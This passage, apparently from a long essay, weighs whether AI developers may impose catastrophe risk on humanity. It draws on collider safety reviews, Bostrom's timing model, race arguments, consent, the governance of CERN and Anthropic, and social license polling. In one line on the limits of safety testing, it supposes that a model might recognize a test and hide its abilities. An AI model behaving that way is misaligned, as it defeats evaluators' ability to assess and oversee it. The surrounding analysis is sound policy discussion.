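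A Faust parameter may be a sensible guide to which risks Aaronson would accept for himself, but it gives him no authority to accept them for anyone else. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, observe that governments have not agreed how much AI risk is tolerable, and argue that the question needs democratic deliberation. Even in the national security survey, whose respondents work to protect American power, 61% thought the probability of an AI catastrophe already met or exceeded the limit they would set for pursuing American leadership in AI.

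Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each model separately. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it seems acceptable for GPT-6 and for every competitor's model too. With independent risks, the chance that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ:

0.98³⁴ = 50.3%

0.98³⁵ = 49.3%

If each release carried a 2% risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson meant his 2% limit to cover AI development as a whole. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700.

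The risks are probably not independent. If the usual training methods make either every model dangerous or none, surviving the first release is good evidence that the rest are safe, and the total risk stays closer to 2%. But this evidence gets weaker as models become more capable, since a flaw that is harmless in a weak system may be fatal in a strong one. A risk below 2% per model could also add up. *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a page by the campaign group PauseAI, quotes Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, as saying he had met nobody in an AI lab who put the risk from training a next-generation model below 1%. At exactly 1% per model, if the risks were independent, the chance of survival would fall below one half after 69 models.

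### How far the comparison with colliders goes

Brookhaven's physicists could point to the Moon, which had survived a vast number of similar collisions. There is no such natural record for superintelligent machines. The nearest substitute is the record of past models. Suppose developers had released 100 models and none had caused a catastrophe. If the next model were like those, its risk of causing one would probably be below about 3%, by the same reasoning as for the driver who never saw a moose. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, that bound would still allow up to about 240 million expected deaths. It also may not apply, because developers are trying to make the next model unlike the earlier ones.

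Nor is there a theory of AI comparable to the physics of strange matter. Developers instead test new models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make weapons. Häggström gives three reasons why passing these tests does not establish safety:

- No finite set of tests can cover everything that users will try, and people kept discovering new abilities in models for months after release.
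- A model might recognize a test and hide what it can do.
- The testers must use the model before anyone knows that it is safe.

Tests can still reveal particular dangers and give developers a reason to stop, but they do not produce the kind of risk bound that Kent could examine in the Brookhaven case.

Collider experiments, like AI development, impose risk repeatedly, and RHIC ran for 25 years. But a physicist could multiply a bound for one collision by the number of collisions, and this calculation does not work for AI models that differ in kind. One advantage of developing models in series is that weak models can reveal problems before anyone builds a strong one, whereas the Trinity physicists could not first test whether a bomb would ignite a smaller atmosphere. This advantage depends on developers being willing to wait when they find a problem.

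Waiting would have cost Brookhaven money, but the safety case would hardly have changed if another laboratory had gone first. If an AI company waits, a competitor may release a similar model within months.

AI could also bring far greater benefits than a collider, including treatments for diseases that kill millions of people, so there is a stronger case for accepting some risk from it. However, physicists publish their discoveries for everyone, while AI companies sell access to their models, and in 2025 Anthropic's own data showed use spreading faster in richer countries.

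### The cost of waiting

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned about extinction for years, has made the strongest case for accepting a large risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that humanity is more like a patient with a fatal heart condition considering dangerous surgery than a person playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless medicine changes radically. A superintelligence that shared our goals might cure ageing.

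His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that without ageing they would live another 1,400, which is what the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds implies. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x must be below about 97%

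Much more modest benefits still justify a large gamble. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. By his formula, if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, one should launch at once when the risk is 10%, wait about eight months when it is 20%, and wait just over nine years when it is 50%. In the last two cases, the launch comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about two percentage points, which is roughly how much the possibility of dying that year would lower a person's chance of benefiting from the launch.

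That is 1.5 billion expected deaths, so the assumptions matter. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, which gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year and makes delay look too deadly. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.76% of the world's population a year. At that rate, the same reasoning favors launching when the risk falls to about 6%. The figure would be somewhat higher after a long wait, since the people waiting would be older. Bostrom's central point still holds, because a 6% risk is far greater than any in the earlier cases.

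The model also leaves out future generations, as Bostrom says. Häggström objects to this omission, and to treating people as if they wanted only long and pleasant lives. He expects that most people would be appalled if someone asked what chance of AI killing everyone in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He offers no survey evidence, but Bostrom also observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. When Bostrom allows for such caution, the delays his model recommends grow, though not dramatically.

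Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom does not mention consent, even though he compares the launch to surgery, which requires the patient's permission. Bostrom acknowledges that people have different interests in the timing. Someone who is old, ill or poor has more reason to want an early launch than a healthy 20-year-old, so there is no single patient whose consent would be enough.

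Delay can also harm people. A sick person who would have lived with an earlier launch has a real complaint against those who blocked it, much like the farmer who might need solar geoengineering. Bostrom also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by driving the work into secret military programmes, and says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly towards powerful AI and then being ready to pause before full deployment. Someone would still have to decide how long the pause should last, and those who stand to gain most may be the wrong people to decide. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should be willing to run even higher ones.

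### "Someone else will build it"

Developers can reply that the risk hardly depends on them. Suppose a careful company could release a model with an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that if it held back, a careless rival would release one with a 10% chance. If the careful company's release kept the rival's model off the market, it would lower expected deaths by 160 million, and refusing to build the model would look like vanity.

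The trouble is that a release seldom keeps rivals out. If both companies go ahead and their risks are independent, the total is:

1 − (0.92 × 0.90) = about 17%

The industry's history suggests that a careful company probably adds to the danger when it joins the race. According to Häggström, OpenAI arose partly from distrust of DeepMind, and Anthropic and xAI from distrust of OpenAI. Each founder had a reason to think that a better company should be in the race, and all four companies are now in it.

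Every competitor can use the same defence, so it would excuse all of them for a risk they create together. Häggström compares this to people who always cheat in a game that everyone would win by cooperating. France's reply to Australia, that other powers had tested far more, had the same weakness.

A country's fear of falling behind China deserves the same answer as the fear of a German bomb. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, an American one would be just as deadly as a Chinese one. Häggström adds that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be more eager than American ones to destroy the world. This answer is weaker if the main fear is what a hostile government would do with an AI it could control.

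The defence has some force. Bostrom estimated that by early 2026 the leading company was only a few months ahead, so a company that paused alone would have gained little time. But if only its rivals prevent a company from slowing down, it should promise to slow down when they do, support rules that would bind everyone, and let outsiders check whether its presence makes the race safer. In September 2026, Axios described the companies as practically begging for regulation or a global pause while still developing AI at full speed. Those appeals are consistent with the defence, but they do not give the companies the right to decide for everyone in the meantime.

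### Does using a product count as consent?

Many millions of people have chosen to use AI models. Their choice seems to be stronger evidence of consent than silence is, because they have read warnings about extinction in the news, they could stop at any time, and some of them pay, which helps fund the next model. Perhaps someone who enjoys AI can hardly complain about its risks, just as a driver who enjoys the roads can hardly complain that other people drive.

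The tacit consent argument works best for harms that come from using the product, such as those caused by acting on a wrong answer, because a user can avoid them by closing the application. A catastrophe would kill her whether or not she had an account. Tacit consent requires a way to refuse the risk, and refusing the product does not provide one. Hume's passenger, who would drown if he left the ship, likewise does not consent to the captain's authority by eating dinner on board.

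Some people also use AI because their employer requires it or their competitors use it. Using one model is little evidence of consent to the next. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Axios cites, concluded that current systems cannot make humanity lose control, so a person might reasonably use those systems and object to building stronger ones.

Even if a billion users all consented to the risk, they could not consent for everyone else. Their use does show that people find the product valuable, which should count in any judgment about whether the risk is worth taking. Whether broad public acceptance could amount to a social license is a separate question.

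### What a fair exchange would require

In *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Decker argues that developing AI isn't wrong merely because it endangers others, since we all endanger others when we drive to work or give someone the flu. Hansson would agree, but he requires that the risk be part of an equitable system that works to the advantage of each person exposed, and AI development does not yet meet that test.

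For a farmer with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe shortens her life expectancy by about five months, and a 10% chance shortens it by four years. She would gain far more than that if AI cured ageing and the treatment reached her village, but she would lose overall if AI mainly made office workers in rich countries more productive. For her to gain overall, somebody would have to make sure that the benefits reached her, and no developer can promise that yet.

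Money alone could not make up the difference. Axios reported in September 2026 that a share sale might value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Divided equally among 8 billion people, that is $250 each. At $10 million per expected death, the price used for the battery experiment, $250 would compensate each person for a 1 in 40,000 risk of death. Hubinger's estimate is at least 4,000 times higher. The company's value excludes what its customers gain, but $10 million per expected death is also too low a price for a risk as large as 10%.

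The benefits would also have to depend on the dangerous kind of AI, just as vaccines could not justify the battery experiment. Bostrom allows that specialized or less advanced systems might produce major medical breakthroughs. Developers could therefore count only the good that superintelligence would do beyond what those systems could do. If a slower route to superintelligence would be safer, they could count only the value of getting that extra good sooner.

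Steigleder's stricter test would allow AI development that prevented greater dangers than it created. This is close to Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progresses rapidly, and the chance of one from AI at 10%. Rapid progress would therefore make the world safer only if the chance of a catastrophe from any cause would otherwise have been above 15%. That is possible, but a developer who relies on this argument needs to show that the chance would have been that high.

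Finally, Hansson's later work requires equal influence as well as a fair share of the benefits. The farmer, or someone who represents her, would need a real chance to change the plans or stop a release. At present she has almost no legal power to do either, whether a company's leaders ask for her views, sell her a subscription or ignore her.

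## CERN and the AI companies: what a public mandate adds

When CERN was about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) in September 2008, some people feared that it would make a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Law and the end of the world* (Cartlidge, 2010) describes tearful callers begging the laboratory not to start. A farmer in Kenya had no more power over the LHC than she has over an AI company, but CERN, unlike any AI company, answered to 20 governments that funded it.

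### How governments approved the collider

CERN's rules are in its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a treaty between European states. Each member state has one vote on the governing Council, however much it pays. A new research programme needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states. The Council also sets the budget and can appoint or dismiss the director-general. CERN may not do military work, and it must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available.

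CERN (1994) announced that 17 of the 19 member states had voted for the LHC at the Council's June 1994 meeting, but five of those delegations still needed their governments to confirm the vote. That left 12 firm votes, one short of two-thirds. Germany and Britain were not ready to vote. The next month, a British minister told the House of Lords that the delay was about money, particularly how much extra the host countries should pay (Hansard, 1994).

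The Council approved the collider by consensus that December. It also agreed that recommendations on the annual budget would need the support of states that together paid 70% of it, which gave Germany, with 22.5%, far more influence over money than a small country had. CERN's announcement (1994) covered the cost, schedule and beam energy but did not mention safety. The governments were still bargaining two years later, and Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* describes how some won cuts in their dues while the Council agreed to build the machine in one stage instead of two.

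### The safety reviews of 2003 and 2008

CERN first published a review of the LHC's dangers in 2003, nine years after its Council had approved the collider. *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003) was written by six physicists, one from CERN and five from institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany. They found "no basis for any conceivable threat" (quoted in Physics World). Some physicists still speculated that microscopic black holes might not evaporate as theory predicts, so in 2007 CERN appointed a second panel: John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano, Igor Tkachev and Urs Wiedemann.

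Both panels relied mainly on cosmic rays, which strike planets and stars with more energy than the LHC can produce. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* puts the number of such collisions on Earth so far at 100,000 times the total expected from the LHC, while CERN's *The safety of the LHC*, written for the public, puts it at about a million times. By the same reasoning as for the driver who never saw a moose, the committee's figure shows only that the LHC's risk was probably below 3 in 100,000. With 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, a risk at that bound would have meant about 200,000 expected deaths. The Sun has received about a billion times the LHC's total, which lowers the bound to 3 in a billion, or 20 expected deaths. The committee estimated that collisions across the universe amount to 30 trillion complete LHC programmes every second.

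These numbers help only if a black hole from a cosmic ray would behave like one from the LHC, and it might not. The second panel dealt with this difficulty in steps:

1. According to established physics, the LHC cannot make black holes at all. Some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space allow it, but they also predict that the black holes would vanish at once.
2. Suppose that one survived and carried an electric charge. Matter would slow it down, so the Earth and the Sun would already have trapped many made by cosmic rays. Both are still here.
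3. Suppose instead that it had no charge. One made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made at the LHC might move slowly enough to stay.
4. White dwarf stars are dense enough to stop even the fast ones. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that are very old, so either such black holes do not exist or they grow too slowly to matter during the life of the solar system.

The last step in the argument came from a paper by Mangano and Steven Giddings, a theorist in California. It makes CERN's case stronger than Brookhaven's because an observation fills the gap left by a difference in speed. For strangelets, the panel relied partly on results from Brookhaven's collider, where years of searches had found none.

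### Who checked the checkers

Cartlidge counts only one outsider among the five members of the second panel, but Johnson says that everyone who wrote the panel's report or the white dwarf paper had some tie to CERN. He compares this to a drug company taking a product to market after five of its own employees had declared it safe. Although CERN has no shareholders, it still had a strong interest in the LHC being found safe. It had given up most of its other research to build the machine, and Johnson thinks it would have been reduced to almost nothing without it.

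CERN replied that outsiders had checked the work. The president of its Council asked the Scientific Policy Committee for an independent opinion, and all 20 of the committee's members, who came from outside the laboratory, endorsed the panel's conclusions. A physics journal also sent the white dwarf paper to anonymous reviewers. This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody checked, but most of the people checking belonged to the same field and hoped to see the results. Ellis told Cartlidge that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion". He may well have been right about the physics, but a reviewer who thinks the outcome is certain is a weak safeguard. CERN protected the public better by publishing the argument, so that any physicist could challenge it.

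### What the mandate left out

The governments that voted in 1994 approved a machine and its budget but not its risk, because nobody had yet examined the risk for them. By 2008 they had both reviews and could have refused to let the collider start, but it had already cost €6.3 billion.

Those governments also represented few of the people exposed. The 20 member states had about 470 million inhabitants, or 7% of the world's population, hardly more than the 6% who lived in the United States at the time of the Trinity test. Representatives of the United States, Canada, Russia, India and Israel attended the June 1994 Council meeting without a vote, and all urged approval. But physicists in their countries hoped to use the machine, so the representatives' support is poor evidence of what people elsewhere would have accepted.

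The courts did not help outsiders. CERN's treaties with Switzerland and France protect it from lawsuits in both countries, and a Swiss court dismissed a case for that reason. In Hawaii, a judge found that American funding for the project did not give her court the power to hear a challenge, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". CERN must offer private parties arbitration or something similar, but Johnson points out that CERN controls the form.

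The Council will have a chance to do better when it considers a new collider. It now has 25 member states and hopes to decide on the machine by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). The collider would smash electrons and positrons together at less than 2% of the energy for which CERN designed the LHC, so it should be an easy case and therefore a good one for trying the early, independent assessment that Kent recommended.

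### How an AI company decides

Anthropic has published its rules for managing the risks of its models in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company describes as voluntary. Its staff must write a report on those risks every three to six months and explain whether the company thinks the benefits justify them. The chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer then make "the ultimate determination" about developing or releasing models, and tell the board of directors afterwards.

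The report itself needs approval from the board and a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when the company's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger other developers are already creating. The extra approval is sensible because every competitor can make the same argument.

Outside review is compulsory only if the company has models that could do the work of its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress, and has removed so much from the public report that an outside expert could not judge the danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the capability condition a very high bar. The trust can ask for a review at other times and must approve the reviewers, powers it gained only in April (Anthropic, 2026). Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and may publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release, and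 the board may see the report and act on it before they finish.

The company can also change these rules. Its board approves changes after consulting the trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. In the February version, it dropped an earlier promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. That may be true, but the company bound by the promise also decided when it no longer applied. At CERN, an amendment to the Convention needs written acceptance from every member state.

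### Boards, trusts and shareholders

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Under the law of Delaware, where the company is registered, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike this balance, so the rest of humanity cannot enforce it.

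The trust is supposed to make up for that. It holds a special class of shares with the power to elect a growing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and Anthropic says that directors appointed by the trust are now a majority of the seven-member board. The four trustees own no part of the company and take no share of its profits. Anthropic says they choose their own successors after consulting the company, so nobody outside the trust has a vote on who represents humanity.

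The trust may also be weaker than its majority suggests. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company needs before it can sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that the founders will keep long-term control through a special share of their own, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust. If so, the trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. Public shareholders will also put pressure on the company. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) expects the demand for profits to test the company's commitment, and The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects the company to ask investors for patience during its first years on the market.

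OpenAI gives a similar role to a charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Under a restructuring in October 2025, the foundation gained the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The foundation also received about 26% of the shares, so unlike Anthropic's trustees, it grows richer when the company does, although it must spend the money on charitable purposes. Nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were mostly overseeing themselves.

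| | CERN, for the LHC | Anthropic, in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | A treaty and the votes of member governments | Company law, shareholders, founders and a private trust |
| Who can stop the work | The Council, which controls the budget and can dismiss the director-general | The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the board; governments only through the law |
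| Who profits | No shareholders, though physicists gain results and careers | Investors, founders and employees |
| Liability | Immune from lawsuits in its host countries | Open to lawsuits, but able to pay only what it is worth |
| Disclosure | Must publish results, and published its safety reviews | Publishes risk reports with parts removed, and keeps its training methods secret |
| Voice for outsiders | Some non-member states attended without a vote | Customers can leave; other people have no formal say |

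### Is a public body the better judge?

CERN seems to do better than the AI companies on most points in the table. Nobody at CERN stood to make a fortune from starting its machine on time. A delegate who approved a reckless machine would have had to answer to a government, which voters in most member states could have removed.

Public ownership alone does not produce these advantages. Los Alamos and the French test site at Mururoa both belonged to governments, and neither was open with the people it endangered. Public bodies are not always careful, either. The effects of a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reached an outside software project. CERN's better record on openness owes a lot to its Convention, which ruled out military work and required publication, and to many governments sharing control.

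The companies have some advantages over CERN. A teacher in Nairobi can cancel her subscription to an AI model, whereas people there have no similar way to influence CERN. But customers can respond only to faults they can see, and a firm that spends millions has far more influence than the teacher does. People too poor to buy the product have no influence of this kind.

Competition also helps by making criticism easier. Johnson worried that the particle physics community was so small that anyone who raised doubts about the LHC might have ruined their standing in it. An AI company's rivals have strong reasons to point out its mistakes, and an unhappy employee can find work elsewhere. But competition also pushes companies to move faster. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to improve its own AI, which is one of the developments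 its safety policy treats as most dangerous.

Liability gives companies a reason to be careful that CERN largely lacks, but only up to a point. A company worth $2 trillion could pay $10 million for each of 200,000 deaths. After that its shareholders would have nothing left to lose, so an accident that killed a billion people would cost them no more than one that killed 200,000. Stopping a company before an accident is harder, because American courts rarely forbid an activity merely for being risky. Johnson found an exception from 1946, when a railway asked a court to stop a coal company from digging that might have caused a landslide onto the railway's trains. The appeals court sided with the railway and said it would "not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". A court could at least hear such a case against an AI company, though a judge would find it much harder to decide whether an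 AI model was dangerous than whether a hillside was.

Some proposals would trade part of this liability for supervision. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that governments authorize private bodies to certify developers who choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers misusing their models. Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and he wants several certifying bodies to compete. Government authorization would give these bodies some public authority, and Ball includes safeguards against their competing by lowering their standards. But developers could choose not to join, and the people exposed to the risk would have no more say than before.

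A public mandate seems to give an institution a better claim to impose a risk on the citizens of the governments that granted it. It adds much less for everyone else. A Kenyan farmer, for example, gains a little because her government can negotiate with other governments more easily than with a company's founders, but she has not authorized anything.

### A CERN for AI

Some people want governments to build frontier AI themselves in an international laboratory. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI" in 2017, mainly to speed up research. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced systems.

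A public laboratory that worked alongside the companies could do useful safety research, but it would add one more competitor and leave the companies' founders with all the power they have now. Only a laboratory with a monopoly would remove the race. Its council could then wait two years for better safety evidence without being overtaken, if members could detect and stop secret projects elsewhere. It could also remove the profit motive and require members to share the benefits with poor countries.

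Other features of CERN would be hard to copy. CERN can publish nearly everything because a paper on the Higgs boson helps nobody build a weapon. An AI laboratory could publish its safety arguments, but publishing a model that could help someone make a virus would be reckless. Governments could also agree to keep CERN civilian because its discoveries had little military use. They would find it much harder to give up military uses of superintelligence, and a laboratory that worked for their armies would soon resemble the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos.

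Money would also be a problem. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, presumably spread over several years. The total is nearly 900 times what CERN spent in 2008. The few countries able to pay for such a laboratory would expect to control it, much as Germany and Britain could hold up the LHC until they liked the terms.

New owners would not make the models easier to understand either. The best available reviewers would still be people who had spent their careers building such systems. If those reviewers made a serious mistake, there would be no rival laboratory to notice it.

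Anthropic itself recommends something less drastic. It says it would probably be best for outside bodies to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough. The companies would keep their profits, but the people who profit would no longer make the final judgment, and governments could set this up without first buying the companies.

A treaty laboratory could also weaken people's legal recourse. If governments gave it CERN's legal immunity, people who can now sue an AI company would be unable to sue the laboratory, and those in countries outside the treaty would also have no vote on its decisions. The drafters could allow lawsuits and give non-members a say over each release, but each concession would reduce the control of the states funding the laboratory, whose support it would need most.

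## Social license: can public acceptance justify frontier AI?

No treaty authorizes an AI company's work, but the company could still argue that the public accepts it. A company has a social license when affected communities and the public informally accept its activity on an ongoing basis, beyond what the law requires. No authority issues this license, and a company can lose it without breaking any law.

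### Where the phrase came from

Many writers credit the phrase "social license" to Jim Cooney, a mining executive who used it at a World Bank conference in March 1997. According to Breakey's *The Social Licence to Operate* (2023), Cooney had noticed that people living near a mine in a developing country, sometimes with help from international campaigners, could disrupt it or make it very expensive to run, even if the national government had approved it. The company therefore needed the residents' acceptance as well as a permit.

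The phrase is older than that. Vanclay (2026), in *Questioning the origin of the expression ‘social licence to operate’*, found that a Shell director used it in a speech in June 1996 and the managing director of an Australian bank used it two months later, both as if everyone knew what it meant. A British inquiry into the future of business, which ran from 1993 to 1995, had already used "licence to operate" in the same sense. Mark Goyder, who directed the inquiry, told Vanclay that he had heard the idea in about 1992 from Robert Malpas, a former managing director at BP, who said it was common in the extractive industries. Vanclay did not find out who coined the phrase.

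Some early users of the term said openly why companies wanted such a license. Goyder wrote in 1993 that a business with good measures of its achievements could more easily "avoid regulation". In 1996 Jerry Ellis, deputy chairman of the mining company BHP, admitted that the company had made a mistake at Ok Tedi in Papua New Guinea, where its mine had polluted a river. He said BHP had dealt with most of the communities along the river but had paid too little attention to the people living where the sediment was worst.

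### Measuring acceptance

Stuart, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptualising social licence to operate*, adopt an influential 2011 definition by Ian Thomson and Robert Boutilier. It describes a social license as the level of approval that a project gets from its stakeholders, meaning the people and groups with an interest in it. In Thomson and Boutilier's model, people who don't think a company legitimate withhold the license. Above that, the level can rise in three steps:

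1. **Legitimacy:** people think the company respects local rules and brings some benefit, so they tolerate it.
2. **Credibility:** they also find that it tells the truth and keeps its promises, so they approve of it.
3. **Trust:** they come to identify with the company and treat its success as their own.

"Legitimacy" here describes what people believe, as it did for Max Weber, and not a right to operate.

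To measure the level, Boutilier and Thomson ask people how strongly they agree with statements about the company, such as whether it listens to them, and average the scores. Suppose that 1,000 people live near a mine and answer on a scale from 1 to 5. The 800 who live upstream give it a 4, and the 200 who live downstream give it a 1:

(800 × 4 + 200 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 3.4

The average is above the midpoint, so the mine appears to have a license, although everybody downstream rejects it. Researchers can report the groups separately, but somebody must decide how much each group's rejection counts. Stuart and colleagues found no agreement about that. Vanclay thinks that a social license is only a metaphor and that nobody should try to measure it. That seems too strict, because a survey might have alerted BHP to the people it had overlooked.

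### Prediction or justification?

When Cooney said a mine had a social license, he was predicting that local opposition probably wouldn't stop it or make it unprofitable. A license in this sense depends on power as much as on opinion. Stuart and colleagues point out that a poor or divided community may reject a mine and be unable to do anything about it. A company that worries only about disruption can then ignore what the community thinks.

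Other people use the phrase "social license" to mean that a community's acceptance gives a company a moral right to operate, and that a company without it ought to stop. Some business ethicists base this on social contract theory, which can support two different standards. One follows Thomas Hobbes and treats the contract as a bargain between parties who pursue their own interests, so a community with little bargaining power may accept very bad terms. The other follows Immanuel Kant and asks what people would have good reason to accept, whether or not they ever accept it. Kant's standard is fairer, but like hypothetical consent, it makes the community's actual opinion almost irrelevant.

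In Breakey's summary, the philosopher Tim Dare accepts that community approval is one consideration but denies that it can settle whether a project should go ahead. Residents might accept a mine because nobody has told them about arsenic in the water, or reject a safe one because of a rumour.

Critics think the idea of social license mostly serves companies. Breakey describes how a company can hold a public meeting, announce that it has a social license and use the claim to fend off stricter laws. Another company may treat the license purely as risk management and calculate how much misconduct people will tolerate before protesting. Businesses also complain, because activists can declare that a lawful company has lost its license and have no obligation to consider new evidence.

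Breakey thinks each of these descriptions is sometimes true, but also defends the idea of a social license. It gives executives a reason to discuss ethical questions they might otherwise neglect. It also helps people whom regulators have failed, because elected politicians find it hard to ignore an industry that has plainly lost public support.

This is a good defence of the idea as a tool for opponents, but it gives less support to companies that claim to have a license. Although a blockade is strong evidence that people reject a mine, Vanclay notes that the absence of one doesn't show that they accept it. They may be uninformed or have given up.

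### Permission to use electricity

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, applied the idea to AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. TechRadar's *Microsoft CEO urges AI developers* (2026) quotes him saying that the industry would "quickly lose even the social permission" to use scarce energy unless AI improved areas like health, education and public services.

Nadella was predicting that the public would lose patience, and he was probably right. But the bargain he described offers people benefits in return for electricity. An AI industry could deliver every benefit on his list while running a serious risk of catastrophe, and he did not suggest that permission to use electricity would include permission to impose that risk.

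Companies are already struggling to get permission for data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built locally (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) and Kennedy's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026), which presents a Pew Research Center survey, both track opposition over several months. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) includes a poll by Heatmap Pro, and Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* has the newest figure.

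Fewer pollsters have asked about trust in the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has a question about the leaders of AI companies, while Gallup (2026) asked about businesses in general.

| Poll | Date in 2026 | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, for Gallup | Published 13 May | U.S. adults | Building an AI data centre in their area | 7 in 10 oppose, 48% strongly |
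| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 June–19 July | 1,320 adult citizens | Building new data centres in their area | 61% oppose, 14% support |
| Kennedy, for Pew | 20 July–9 August | 10,548 adults | Effect of data centres on quality of life nearby | 49% say mostly bad |
| Heatmap Pro, via TechRadar | Mid-August | 2,045 registered voters | Building a data centre nearby | 75% oppose |
| Rasmussen Reports | Published 23 November | Voters | Building a data centre locally | 57% would oppose |
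| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | U.S. adults | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | 74% not so much or none, 24% some or a lot |
| Gallup | 2026 | U.S. adults | Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly | 27% some or a lot |

The pollsters asked different people different questions, so Rasmussen's lower figure in November doesn't show that opposition has eased. Annenberg, for example, let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, and 25% did. Comparing a pollster's results with its own earlier ones is more reliable. Annenberg found 49% opposed in February and March, 12 points lower than in the summer. In Pew's surveys, the share who thought data centres were mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% in January to 49%.

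This opposition appears to be mainly about the data centres themselves. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the resources that data centres use. Opposition rose by 12 points in Annenberg's surveys, while expectations of AI's effect on the country hardly changed. Heavy users of AI were also about as likely to oppose a local data centre (60%) as people who never used AI (64%).

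*AI backlash is brewing* (2026), an article from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that the data centre protests and the unease about frontier AI come from the same failure, in which a few companies make the decisions and the people affected have little influence. That may well be true, but campaigners against superintelligence should not count a protester as a supporter just because she wants a lower electricity bill.

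### Popular products, distrusted companies

In Annenberg's survey, 59% of people said they had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Only 24% of people in Quinnipiac's poll had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If both figures are about right, a large share of Americans must use AI without trusting those leaders:

59% − 24% = 35%

This is a minimum, because it assumes that everyone who trusts the leaders also uses AI.

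A person can distrust a company and still use its product without contradiction, just as she may keep her money in a bank she dislikes because she needs an account. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that people's leading positive associations with American AI companies were practical, such as access to information. On Thomson and Boutilier's scale, the companies have earned some tolerance by being useful but are far from the top. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% had no trust at all in the companies' leaders.

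People who use AI more are less pessimistic about it. Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. The gap remained after controlling for differences such as party, age and education. This may be because experience reassures people or because pessimists avoid AI.

Familiarity can also produce acceptance without any judgment about risk. Breakey notes that communities often accept established industries simply because they are used to them. Each harmless model could therefore make the public more relaxed about the next one, even if it is much more dangerous.

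### From a mining town to humanity

Suppose a company wants to dig a copper mine beside a town of 1,000 people. The company can identify nearly everyone who will breathe the dust, and they can all meet in one hall. The copper is under their land, so the company cannot move the project. If the residents block the road, the mine loses money every day. Under these conditions, it is fairly sensible to say that the town can grant or withdraw a social license.

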